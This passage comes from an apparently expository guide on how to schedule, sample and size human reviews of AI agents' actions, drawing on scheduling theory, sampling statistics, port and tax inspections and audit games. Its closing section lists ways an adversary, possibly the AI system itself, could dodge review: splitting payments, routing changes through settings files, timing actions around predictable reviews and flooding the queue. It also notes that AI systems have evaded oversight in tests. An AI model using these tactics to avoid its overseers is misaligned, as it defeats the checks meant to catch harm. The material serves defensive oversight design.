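2. Repeat until no gap is longer than 22. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 8, 17, 42, 55 and 72 become 3, 4, 8, 13.75 and 17.
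3. Round the longer gaps down to whole numbers. This makes the task harder, as merging and shortening did, so a schedule for the final set always gives one for the original.

Halving can produce fractions, so Kawamura had to define what a fractional gap means. A gap of 3.5 requires at least one slot in every four, two in every seven, and so on. The final list had 25,592,972 sets of gaps, which Kawamura reduced to 676,225 by dropping those that were easier versions of others. The program found schedules for all of them, and needed only about 60,000 full searches because solving one short set often solved many longer ones.

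In *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound*, Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues (2026) extended the 5/6 density threshold to fractional gaps. They also proved that when n categories have a density of at most 5/6, some schedule repeats within fewer than 4 × 2ⁿ slots, or fewer than 128 for five categories. If the shortest gap is at least 4, the threshold rises to 17/20.

Many sets above the threshold also have schedules. With the shorter gap for payments, the four categories have gaps of 3, 3, 8 and 12 and a density of 0.875. Production changes and payments can each take every third slot, and the remaining slots can rotate through code, messages, code and nothing. Kawamura also gives a short proof that if a company uses only two different gap lengths, any density up to 1 is achievable. In general, though, deciding whether a set has a schedule is NP-hard. This hardly matters for small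 sets, because *Towards the 5/6-Density Conjecture of Pinwheel Scheduling* (Gasieniec, Smith and Wild, 2021) gives a list of 23 schedules that covers every achievable set of up to five gaps.

Pinwheel scheduling assumes that every visit fits into one slot. If a code change takes 25 minutes to review and overruns its slot, the reviewer has to stop partway or delay every later review. The company can leave some slots free to absorb overruns, which is another reason to stay below the threshold.

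### Restless bandits and Whittle's index

Fixed gaps don't change in response to what reviewers have recently found. A more ambitious approach is to calculate at each step which visits would do the most good in the long run, using a mathematical model called the *restless bandit*, named after slot machines. The model has many "arms", each with a state, such as good or bad, that can change whether or not anyone acts on it. A decision-maker can visit only a few arms at each step. In review, an arm might be a category whose agents are either working properly or have gone wrong. The company becomes less certain which is true the longer it goes without checking.

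Finding the best policy exactly is too hard for large problems. In 1988, Whittle suggested calculating an index for each arm separately. *Whittle's index* is the smallest payment for leaving an arm alone that would make doing so as good as visiting it. With one step left, an arm's index is 0.3 if a visit would raise its chance of being in the good state from 60% to 90%, and 0.05 if a visit would raise it from 90% to 95%. When more steps remain, the index also includes later benefits.

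At each step, the decision-maker visits the arms with the highest indices. With many arms, this is close to the best possible policy, provided that each arm is indexable, meaning that whenever leaving it alone is best for some payment, leaving it alone is also best for any larger payment.

A policy can be close to optimal and still never visit many arms. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 arms with ten visits at each of 1,000 steps. An equal split would have given each arm 100 visits, but the index policy never visited almost half of the arms. Their *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports a similar result over 100 steps.

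These simulations model health workers visiting patients. Every patient benefits from a visit, but workers following the index skip those who would benefit less than others. Calculating the index also requires knowing how each arm changes with and without a visit. If the example company's estimates for a category were wrong, an index policy, like the priority index, could leave that category unreviewed, and the company might never discover the error.

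### What guaranteed visits cost

Researchers have tried two main fixes. One guarantees every arm a visit within a set interval. Li and Varakantham follow the index until an arm is about to miss its guarantee, then substitute it for the lowest-ranked arm chosen for that step. They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal under certain conditions on how the arms change.

They tested a guarantee of two visits per interval to each of 100 arms, with ten visits available per step. The loss was small for intervals of 30 steps or more and significant for 15 steps. Visiting every arm twice takes 200 visits, but 15 steps provide only 150, so no schedule could have fully met the 15-step guarantee. The density check from pinwheel scheduling would have shown this before any simulation.

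The other repair gives every arm a minimum probability of a visit at each step. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) chose it in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* because they found no workable way to build a time guarantee into Whittle's index. The index treats each arm separately, but whether an arm is visited in time depends on how all the others rank. Their method, ProbFair, assigns each arm a fixed probability above the minimum, chosen to maximize long-run reward, and then draws exactly as many arms as there are visits.

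Herlihy and colleagues compared the two repairs on 100 synthetic arms with 20 visits per step over 180 steps. An equal split would give each arm 36 visits. The table shows the benefit of each policy as a percentage of what the unrestricted index achieved. The interval method has a range because they tried placing the required visits at the start of each interval, at the end, and at random, with random placement doing best.

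| Minimum visits per arm | Minimum probability | Guaranteed visit within an interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 (on average, or one every 18 steps) | 89% | 86–91% |
| 18 (on average, or one every 10 steps) | 81% | 77–82% |

Visiting all arms in strict rotation achieved only 57%, and choosing them at random achieved 50%. Modest guarantees therefore kept most of the benefit, and the two repairs lost about the same amount. Without the guarantee, ProbFair achieved 97% of the index's benefit even though it ignores the arms' current states, so nearly all of its loss came from the guarantee.

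Only the interval method can guarantee a maximum gap between visits. If an arm has the minimum visit probability of 10% per step, it has a 35% chance of no visit in ten steps and a 4% chance of none in thirty. Random visits are harder to anticipate, though. The percentage losses come from invented arms with known behaviour, so a review team shouldn't expect the same figures, but it can expect its losses to rise with the share of its time that the guarantees take up.

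### How European ports time ship inspections

Port authorities have used risk-based gaps for years. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, is an agreement among 27 maritime authorities, most of them European, that inspect visiting foreign ships for safety, pollution controls and working conditions. Each ship has a risk profile, which sets when its next inspection is due. Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* gives the current intervals:

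| Ship's risk profile | Authorities may inspect from | Authorities must inspect after |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

The months count from the ship's last inspection anywhere in the region, and every inspection restarts the count, whatever prompted it. Between the two dates, inspectors can choose a convenient moment. After the second date, the ship becomes Priority I, which means an authority must inspect it. Serious events, such as a collision on the way to port, also make a ship Priority I, no matter how recent its last inspection was.

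New EU rules that take effect on 6 July 2027 will keep the same intervals but change the risk profile. According to Paris MoU (2026), the profile will take account of environmental defects, and authorities will rate flag states differently. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, a ship gets two points towards a high-risk profile if its flag state performs poorly and two if its operating company does. It gets one more if it is over 12 years old and one if it is a type such as an oil tanker or passenger ship.

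The rules also allow for some missed inspections. Each EU country must inspect every Priority I ship that calls, and must carry out its share of the region's total inspections. But under the new text, a country still complies if it misses no more than 10% of its Priority I ships. If more of these ships call than its share of inspections would cover, it may miss up to 40%, as long as it completes that share. A review team could similarly set a limit on how many reviews may run past the longest permitted gap, and record each one that does.

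A ship's gap can still exceed its limit, because nobody can inspect a ship that stays away. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* explains that an overdue ship must be inspected at its next port call. The Paris MoU acknowledges that some ships avoid its ports on purpose. Similarly, if a company's AI produces nothing in a category for a month, the next output in that category should go straight to a reviewer.

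The example company could use the same design for its 200 small categories. Reviewing each one weekly takes about 29 reviews a day. If it reviewed each of 20 high-risk categories every 2 days, 60 standard ones every 5 days and 120 low-risk ones every 20 days, it would need 28 reviews a day (10 + 12 + 6). The longest gap in the high-risk categories would fall from 7 days to 2.

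## Sampling at random and sizing the guarantees

A review every two days reveals little about a category if reviewers can choose which item to read. Suppose the example company's reviewers must read 12 code changes a day and pick short ones because they are busy. If the agents make all their mistakes in long changes, the reviewers will meet their floor every day without finding a bad change, and their records will look the same as those of a category with no bad items.

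A floor gives evidence about a whole category only if chance decides which items reviewers read. Software should make the draw, for example by dividing the day's 1,000 code changes into 12 consecutive blocks of about 83 and picking a random position in each block in advance. Every change then has about the same chance of review, and the reviews are spread over the day. If a reviewer skips a change because it is hard to follow, the software should record it as unreviewed, because substituting an easier one would mean the sample was no longer chosen by chance.

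The draw also has to include items that a monitor has passed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an automated auditor flags answers as wrong and a judge reviews the flagged answers. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability, so every answer has at least that chance of review, however badly the auditor performs.

### The chance of missing a problem

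If a share p of a category's items are bad, a randomly chosen item is good with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random reviews find nothing wrong is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 20% of code changes are bad, the probability that 12 randomly chosen reviews include no bad change is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The floor therefore has about a 93% chance of including at least one bad change on the first day.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same formula to plan audits at AI companies. Auditors would question researchers about work done largely by AI, to check that some responsible person understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning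 signs when failures are rare, but to choose some projects at random too. The random audits are still needed because the formula doesn't apply to audits chosen by warning signs.

Finding one bad item doesn't prove that the rate is high. If 2% of code changes are bad, as the company estimates, 12 daily reviews will include a bad one on more than one day in five. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to disease surveillance, likewise says that if every test is negative, the disease is probably rarer than the chosen threshold, but a positive test doesn't show that it is more common.

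The company could raise an alarm only when reviewers find two bad changes in one day. At a true rate of 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 43 days. At 20%, it would have a 73% chance of raising the alarm on the first day and a 92% chance of raising it within two days.

### What a clean record proves

Reviewers who find nothing wrong can use the formula in reverse to work out how high the bad rate might still be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, do this for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

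(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

If reviewers read 90 random internal edits a day for 20 days and find no bad ones, the upper bound on the rate of bad edits is 3/1,800, or about 0.17%. At that rate, a bad edit would have to do about 40 units of harm, rather than the 1 unit the company estimates, to justify moving review time from payments to edits.

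However, if 0.1% of edits are bad, as the company estimates, the chance of finding none in 1,800 reviews is only 17%. Finding one bad edit would raise the upper bound to about 0.26%, and finding two would raise it to 0.35%. Edits would stay at the bottom of the ranking in either case.

The bound applies to the category as a whole, so a small part of it may still have a problem. The rule of three also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but each subgroup has fewer observations. If the company divides internal edits into 40 equal groups, each gets about 45 of the 1,800 reviews, and a group with a clean record still has an upper bound of 6.7% on its rate.

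Pooling 20 days of reviews also assumes that the agents behaved the same way throughout. If the company switched to a new AI model yesterday, only yesterday's 90 reviews apply to it, and the bound is 3.3%.

No sample can show that a category contains no bad items. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, that would require a perfect test of every individual. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million reviews that find nothing bad. Random sampling therefore can't replace identifying the few actions that could cause a catastrophe.

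### When reviewers miss bad items

Both calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognises every bad item. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) makes the same assumption in its mathematical model, where an audit always reveals and corrects an error. If the catch rate is s, a random review finds a bad item with probability p × s, so the chance of finding nothing rises to

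(1 − ps)ⁿ

and the rule of three becomes 3/(ns). With a catch rate of 0.8, the 12 daily reviews have an 88% chance of revealing a 20% bad rate among code changes on the first day. With a catch rate of 0.5, the chance is 72%. The bound on internal edits rises from 0.17% to 0.21% and 0.33%.

The table shows how many clean random reviews it takes to rule out a given bad rate with 95% confidence:

| Bad rate to rule out | Catch rate 1 | Catch rate 0.8 | Catch rate 0.5 |
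|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 14 | 18 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their samples this way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They searched transcripts of AI agents at work for faults in the tests the agents were taking, such as answers left where an agent could find them. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, they called for about 75 clean transcripts if people read them, assuming people catch 80% of faults, or about 120 if an AI scanner read them, assuming it catches 50%.

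They described a 50% catch rate as conservative, but five of their eight combinations of scanner and fault type fell below it when checked against human verdicts. The lowest catch rate was 17%. At that rate, ruling out a 5% fault rate would take about 350 clean transcripts. The 17% figure is very uncertain because the reviewers confirmed only ten faults of that type.

### When items fail together

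The formulas also assume that items fail independently. If one faulty instruction spoils all ten edits in an agent's task, reading all ten reveals little more than reading one. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a correction called the *design effect*, for animals that live in herds and so tend to catch the same diseases:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ICC

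Here b is the number of items reviewed from each group. ICC, the intracluster correlation, is 0 if items in a group fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would produce an equally precise estimate.

If reviewers read internal edits ten at a time from 180 agent tasks, and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,800 reviews are then worth about 327 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.17% to 0.92%. The company can't estimate the ICC from a record with no failures, because there is no pattern of failures to measure. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials with no adverse events, which posed the same problem, and calculated the bound for ICCs of 0, 0.5 and 1. The company can largely avoid the problem by drawing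 single edits from the whole day's work, so that few come from the same task.

### The price of the floors

Suppose the company reserves 300 minutes a day, a fifth of its review capacity, for the three categories that the ranking leaves unread. Reviewers would otherwise use this time to review 100 payments.

| Category | Random reviews a day | Minutes | Harm these reviews prevent | Harm prevented if spent on payments | Net cost |
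|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C. Customer messages | 60 | 90 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| D. Code changes | 12 | 120 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| E. Internal edits | 90 | 90 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| **Total** | **162** | **300** | **3.7** | **20.0** | **16.3** |

If the company's estimates are right, the floors lower the harm prevented from 110 to about 94 units a day, or by 15%.

If 20% of code changes are actually bad, correcting the company's estimate raises the harm prevented from 110 to 300 units a day, as calculated earlier. One day of that gain is more than is lost to the floors in 11 days. Over 250 working days, the floors reduce the harm prevented by about 4,100 units, while correcting the error at the start of the year adds about 47,500. On these figures, the floors are worth having if the chance of such an error is above about 9%.

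The argument is weaker for smaller errors. If 10% of code changes are bad, moving reviewers to them prevents 150 units a day, a gain of only 40. The floors are then worthwhile only if the chance of such an error is at least 41%. These figures omit errors in the other two categories. They also omit the benefit of repairing a faulty agent, which could easily exceed the benefit of moving reviewers.

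The floor for internal edits is larger than it needs to be. Ruling out a bad rate of 6.7%, the break-even point calculated earlier, takes only 44 clean reviews, or three days at 15 reviews a day. Returning the other 75 minutes to payments raises the harm prevented from 94 to about 99 units a day.

### Combining targeted and random reviews

A company that uses both a ranking and random floors can't simply pool the two sets of review results, because reviewers see a far larger share of the suspicious items than of the rest.

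Suppose the agents make 20,000 code changes in 20 days. A monitor flags 200, and reviewers read all of them and find 60 bad. Reviewers also read a random 240 of the 19,800 unflagged changes and find 4 bad. Of the 440 reviewed changes, 64 (14.5%) are bad, but this greatly overstates the rate among all 20,000 changes.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the estimate by counting each reviewed item as 1/π items, where π is its chance of being reviewed. The flagged changes were certain to be reviewed, so each counts once. Each unflagged change had a chance of 240/19,800, so it counts as 82.5. The estimated number of bad changes is

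60 × 1 + 4 × 82.5 = 390

or just under 2% of the 20,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repeated samples. An item with a one-in-ten chance of review counts as ten when reviewers read it and as nothing when they don't, so on average it counts as one.

But any single estimate can be far off. If reviewers had found three bad unflagged changes instead of four, the estimate would have been about 308, and with five it would have been 473. The lower an item's chance of review, the more one finding changes the estimate. The method also requires every item to have some chance of review, and the software to record that chance when it makes the draw, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

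The correction was large in the study by Mohl and colleagues, who deliberately read a larger share of the transcripts their scanners had flagged than of those they hadn't. One scanner had caught 14 of the 20 ambiguous answer formats that people confirmed, an apparent catch rate of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, because each of the six it missed represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read.

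The nested categories described earlier also need weighting. If a small category gets a guaranteed weekly review, its items are more likely to be reviewed than others in the same broad category, so the company has to give those items less weight when it estimates the overall bad rate. Weighting corrects only for how items were selected. If reviewers miss a fifth of the bad items they read, the estimate will still be a fifth too low.

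### Tax audits that also measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept its random and targeted audits separate. Each year it audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it audits other returns that look suspicious to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), three of whom were at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

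Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works like this:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency can choose to audit a few of the highest-ranked returns with certainty.
3. Software groups the remaining returns by predicted risk and gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection. A single setting controls how much higher.
4. Software draws a group, then a random return within it, until it has used up the year's audits.
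5. Inverse-probability weighting turns the results into an estimate for all taxpayers.

The researchers simulated this with the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the amount of unpaid tax was known. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The researchers ran each method on 20 different subsamples of the data. The table shows the total unpaid tax found, the average error of the estimate for all taxpayers (its bias), how much the estimate varied between subsamples (its standard deviation), and the share of audits that found less than $200.

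| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Variation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
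| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits. Chance could explain the difference between the amount it found and the amount found by choosing the highest predictions. Its estimates were nearly unbiased, while those based on the highest predictions were off by about 16% on average.

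But an unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. The typical error, including both bias and random variation, was about 19% when auditors took the highest predictions first and about 25% for the more accurate version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. In any single run, the biased method would usually have been closer to the true value. It loses this advantage when the agency averages estimates over several years, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. An agency that audits only the highest predictions also can't tell how large its bias is.

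A review team could copy this design by giving every item some chance of review and raising that chance with the item's risk score. But nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200, while only one in 50 code changes in the running example is bad. With so few bad items to count, the company's estimates would vary much more. Henderson and colleagues limit this variation by giving each group a minimum chance of selection.

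### Dividing reviews among categories

The usual way to divide a fixed number of random reviews among categories to learn the most is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. A category should get more reviews if its results vary more or an error in its estimate matters more, and fewer if its reviews are expensive.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, write the rule as

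n ∝ √(w × A / c)

where w is a category's importance, A the variance of its results and c the cost of a review. The weighted squared error of an estimate from n reviews is w × A / n, so one more review reduces it by about w × A / n², or w × A / (c × n²) per unit of cost. If this figure were higher in one category than another, moving a review there would reduce the total error. At the best split it is therefore equal everywhere, and solving for n gives the square root. A category with four times the variance of another gets only twice as many reviews.

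Suppose the example company wants the best estimate of the total harm in its three unread categories, which is about 294 units a day on current estimates. Neyman allocation divides the same 300 minutes differently from the floors priced above:

| Category | Floors priced above | Neyman allocation |
|---|---:|---:|
| C. Customer messages | 60 | 33 |
| D. Code changes | 12 | 23 |
| E. Internal edits | 90 | 23 |
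| **Typical error of the estimate after 20 days** | **94 units** | **75 units** |

Code changes get nearly twice as many reviews, even though each takes ten minutes, because they account for about two-thirds of the expected harm and most of the uncertainty.

### Learning the variances along the way

Neyman allocation needs the variances in advance, but the company learns them only by reviewing, so Ye and colleagues update the split as results come in. They study organisations that combine cheap AI predictions with a limited number of human answers, called labels, across many questions. Their A is the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction. The method collects three labels for each question, estimates A, and adds a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. It then buys the next label where the formula predicts the largest reduction in error per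 unit of cost, and repeats. The margin keeps the method from undersampling questions whose first few labels made A look small by chance.

In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of an ideal split, which requires knowing every variance in advance. With an equal split, where each question gets the same number of labels, the expected error was 36.4% above the ideal. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels to match the actual error of an equal split.

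The gain was much smaller on real survey data, where an AI model had predicted more than 2,000 respondents' answers to 68 questions. The method saved at most 4.5% of labels. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate. The variances differed less than in the simulation, so an equal split was already only about 10% above the ideal.

Yes-or-no questions caused most of the trouble with small samples. When early answers to such a question nearly all agreed, the method classified the question as easy and stopped collecting labels too soon. Review verdicts are also yes-or-no, and bad items are rare. If 2% of code changes are bad, the first three reviews will all be clean 94% of the time. A company that updates its split too early could neglect a category because its first few reviews were clean.

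But review categories can differ far more than survey questions do. When Ye and colleagues altered the survey data so that importance, cost and variance differed together, their method's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. In the running example, a bad code change does ten times as much harm as a bad internal edit and takes ten times as long to review. A reasonable policy would be to keep fixed floors large enough to detect serious problems and use the square-root rule only for random reviews beyond them.

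### Choosing the number of reviews

Detecting a problem takes far fewer reviews than measuring it. In an example from Stevenson, estimating the share of cattle with a disease to within three percentage points, when about 15% have it, requires testing 545 animals. With a perfect test, 19 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one infected animal. Floors should therefore be sized for detection, and the company can order a larger sample when something turns up. For each category:

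1. **Choose the smallest bad rate worth detecting, p.** This is the lowest rate that would change what the company does. For moving reviewers away from payments, it is 5% for customer messages and 6.7% for code changes and internal edits. If the company would repair an agent at a lower rate, it should use that rate.
2. **Choose the longest acceptable delay, T, in days.** If 6.7% of code changes are bad, they do about 667 units of harm a day, so each extra day is expensive.
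3. **Choose the acceptable chance of a miss.** At 5%, the number of random reviews needed is n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps), or about 3/(ps), where s is the measured catch rate.
4. **Multiply n by the design effect** if several items will come from the same agent task.
5. **Divide by T** to get the number of reviews a day.
6. **Work out the price** as the harm those minutes would prevent elsewhere, minus the harm the random reviews prevent. If it is too high, the company can accept a longer delay or detect only higher rates.
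7. **Decide in advance what happens after a bad item.** For example, one bad item could lead to 50 more random reviews in that category, and two in a day could stop the agent.

With a catch rate of 0.8 in every category and a delay of five days, the example company needs these floors:

| Category | Rate worth detecting | Reviews needed | Reviews a day | Minutes a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C. Customer messages | 5% | 74 | 15 | 22.5 |
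| D. Code changes | 6.7% | 55 | 11 | 110 |
| E. Internal edits | 6.7% | 55 | 11 | 11 |

These floors take 143.5 minutes a day and reduce the harm prevented by about 6%, compared with 15% for the 300-minute version. The five-day delay applies to a bad rate right at the threshold, and reviewers will usually find worse problems sooner. If 20% of code changes are bad, 11 reviews on the first day have an 85% chance of catching at least one, even with a catch rate of 0.8.

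The number of reviews required rises quickly as the allowed delay gets shorter. To detect a 6.7% bad rate among code changes within one day, reviewers would have to read 55 changes a day. That would take 550 minutes, more than a third of the company's review capacity, and this floor alone would reduce the harm prevented by 23%.

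## Keeping adversaries from gaming the queue

The sampling formulas work if the choice of what to review doesn't affect where bad items appear. This is true of most mistakes, but not of harmful actions by someone who knows how the company chooses what to review and wants to avoid it. This adversary may be a user who instructs an agent, an outsider who plants text where an agent will read it, or the AI system itself. AI systems have sometimes evaded oversight in tests, so a company can't rule out that its own system will.

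### What a known order lets someone do

An adversary's simplest tactic is to act where little is reviewed. Under the example company's ranking, nobody reads code changes, so an adversary can make a harmful one without disguising it.

An adversary who wants to change something in a well-reviewed category may try to get the action sorted into a less-reviewed one. Sorting actions by the system they touch prevents the adversary from doing this with a false label, but not by acting indirectly. For example, editing a settings file that the live system reads is in effect a production change, but the software would classify it as an internal edit. The company has to find such files and move them to category A.

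An adversary can evade any rule based on size by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If reviewers read every payment above $10,000, five payments of $9,000 move $45,000 without a review. Random review makes splitting riskier. If each payment has a 27% chance of review, one large payment escapes 73% of the time, but five small ones all escape only 21% of the time. Random review helps only if a reviewer can tell from one small payment that it is part of something bad, so the software should also add up payments from the same task or to the same account and rank each group as a single item.

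An agent can time its actions to avoid review if reviewers work in a predictable order. If they start with the morning's payments and run out of time after 300, the afternoon's payments go unread. A fixed rotation has a similar weakness. An agent that knows when a reviewer opens the newest code change can submit its own just afterwards, and by the next visit its change will no longer be the newest. Choosing at random from everything that has arrived since the last visit removes this advantage.

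Finally, an adversary can flood the queue. As calculated earlier, 150 extra production changes a day are enough to end the review of payments, even if all of them are harmless.

### Two categories and 60 reviews

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which one side decides what to check and the other decides where to break the rules. Suppose two categories each contain 100 items a day, and reviewers can read 60 items in total. A harmful act that escapes review gains the adversary 10 units in one category and 5 in the other, and the company loses the same amount, while an act that reviewers catch gains the adversary nothing. The adversary knows what fraction of each category is reviewed and chooses the one with the higher expected gain.

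| Schedule | Coverage of 10-unit category | Coverage of 5-unit category | Expected gain in 10-unit category | Expected gain in 5-unit category |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict priority | 60% | 0% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Even split | 30% | 30% | 7.00 | 3.50 |
| Equal gains | 53% | 7% | 4.67 | 4.67 |

Strict priority leaves the adversary 5 units, because the 5-unit category has no reviews. To lower that figure, the company has to move some reviews there, but each one it moves makes the 10-unit category more attractive. The best it can do is to make the two equally attractive. If p₁ and p₂ are the coverages of the 10-unit and 5-unit categories, then

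10 × (1 − p₁) = 5 × (1 − p₂) and p₁ + p₂ = 0.6

The solution is p₁ = 8/15, or 53%, and p₂ = 1/15, or 7%. Moving a review from one category to the other would raise the adversary's expected gain in the category that lost it, so the adversary would target that category.

The items that make up these percentages must be chosen at random. If reviewers read the first 53 items in the 10-unit category every day, an adversary can wait until the 54th and gain the full 10 units.

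The improvement over strict priority is only 7%, and it disappears with fewer than 50 reviews. An adversary can then expect to gain more than 5 units from the 10-unit category even if every review goes there, so strict priority is correct. It is also correct with 60 reviews if reviewers recognise only 80% of the bad items they read. Assigning all 60 to the 10-unit category would catch 48% of harmful acts there, leaving the adversary with an expected gain of 5.2 units and no reason to switch.

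The same method works for the running example if an adversary gains as much as the company loses. Under the ranking, the adversary's best target is a payment, with a gain of 20 × 0.625 = 12.5 units. The schedule that minimises the adversary's best option reviews 88% of production changes and 40% of payments, which reduces the gain to 11.9 units. It prevents about 109 units of harm a day from ordinary mistakes, compared with 110 under the ranking. But it still reviews no code changes, customer messages or internal edits, because an adversary would gain less than 11.9 units from any one of them.

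### A third category that gets nothing

Suppose the game with 60 reviews has a third category of 100 items, where an undetected act gains the adversary 3 units. The adversary can already expect 4.67 units by attacking elsewhere, so the third category isn't worth attacking even if none of it is reviewed. Reviewing it would take reviews away from categories that are worth attacking. The best schedule for deterrence therefore assigns it no reviews unless the company can do more than 110 a day.

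Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, found the same pattern in a more general model. People make claims that pay different amounts, and an authority can check only some of them. One of their examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. With a fixed number of audits, once there are enough to keep some people honest, the authority can do best with a policy of this form:

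audit probability = (payment for the claim − u) / penalty for a false claim

Here u is the expected gain from lying, which is the same for every kind of claim the authority audits. The authority does not audit claims that yield less than u.

So a schedule designed to defeat adversaries can leave a category with no reviews, just as one designed to catch mistakes can, and the company has to set minimums separately. A minimum of five reviews for the 3-unit category raises the adversary's best gain from 4.67 to 4.83. A minimum of ten raises it to 5 and takes the last review from the 5-unit category, which then needs a minimum too.

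The floor protects against a wrong estimate of how much an act is worth to adversaries. If an act in the 3-unit category is really worth 8 units, an adversary who knows this can gain all 8 whenever the category has no coverage, and the company's records will never show it. Five random reviews a day reduce the expected gain only to 7.6. But if the adversary acts on ten different days, reviewers have a 40% chance of opening at least one of the harmful items, and the company can then correct its estimate.

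### Committing to the odds

In a *Stackelberg game* between a company and an adversary, the company moves first and the adversary responds. *Audit Games* (2013) uses one to model a hospital and an employee who might misuse its records. The hospital commits to a strategy for inspecting its targets, and the employee then chooses the most rewarding violation. The model suits an adversary who has watched the auditors for some time, or an organisation that publishes its audit algorithm.

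If random reviews stop people from submitting false payments, reviewers find none, and the reviews look like a waste. A manager who judges each review by what it finds will then cut the reviews, and false payments will become worthwhile again. The company avoids this by committing to a level of coverage in advance and keeping to it even when reviews find nothing.

An example from Das and colleagues shows how sharply behaviour can change with the audit probability, p. An honest low claim earns 1 unit. A false high claim earns 2, minus a penalty of 4 if the authority audits it, so lying earns 2 − 4p on average. At p = 1/4, lying and honesty earn the same. Slightly below that, everyone with a low claim lies, and slightly above it, nobody does. A company that relies on deterrence should therefore set its coverage a little above the calculated threshold, especially as it can only guess at the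 gains and penalties.

Das and colleagues also proved that adjusting the odds in response to incoming claims gives no advantage, as long as penalties rise no faster than payments in proportion. Their model assumes that no single person can noticeably change the overall mix of claims, so the result wouldn't hold for one user who floods the queue. Otherwise, it supports using simple, stable odds that people can understand.

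The company must also be able to provide the coverage it announces. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models inspectors who can each check only some of the targets, for instance because the others require different expertise or authority. If only one of the example company's five reviewers can judge code, the company can't review more than 30 code changes a day, even if the calculated number is higher.

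### What penalties add

So far, a caught adversary has lost only the gain from the act. If there is also a penalty F, the expected gain becomes

(1 − p) × G − p × F

where G is the gain from an undetected act and p is the coverage. The act stops paying once p reaches G / (G + F). The table shows the best way to divide 60 reviews among the three categories at different penalties:

| Penalty if caught | Coverage of 10-unit category | Coverage of 5-unit category | Coverage of 3-unit category | Adversary's best expected gain |
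|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 53% | 7% | 0% | 4.67 |
| 5 | 44% | 16% | 0% | 3.40 |
| 10 | 38% | 17% | 5% | 2.40 |
| 20 | 32% | 18% | 11% | 0.55 |
| 25 | 29% | 17% | 11% | 0 |

Fifty-six reviews are enough to make every violation unprofitable when the penalty is 25. Higher penalties also keep the 3-unit category from going unreviewed. When the adversary can gain little from the other categories, even a small gain becomes its best option, so the company has to review that category too.

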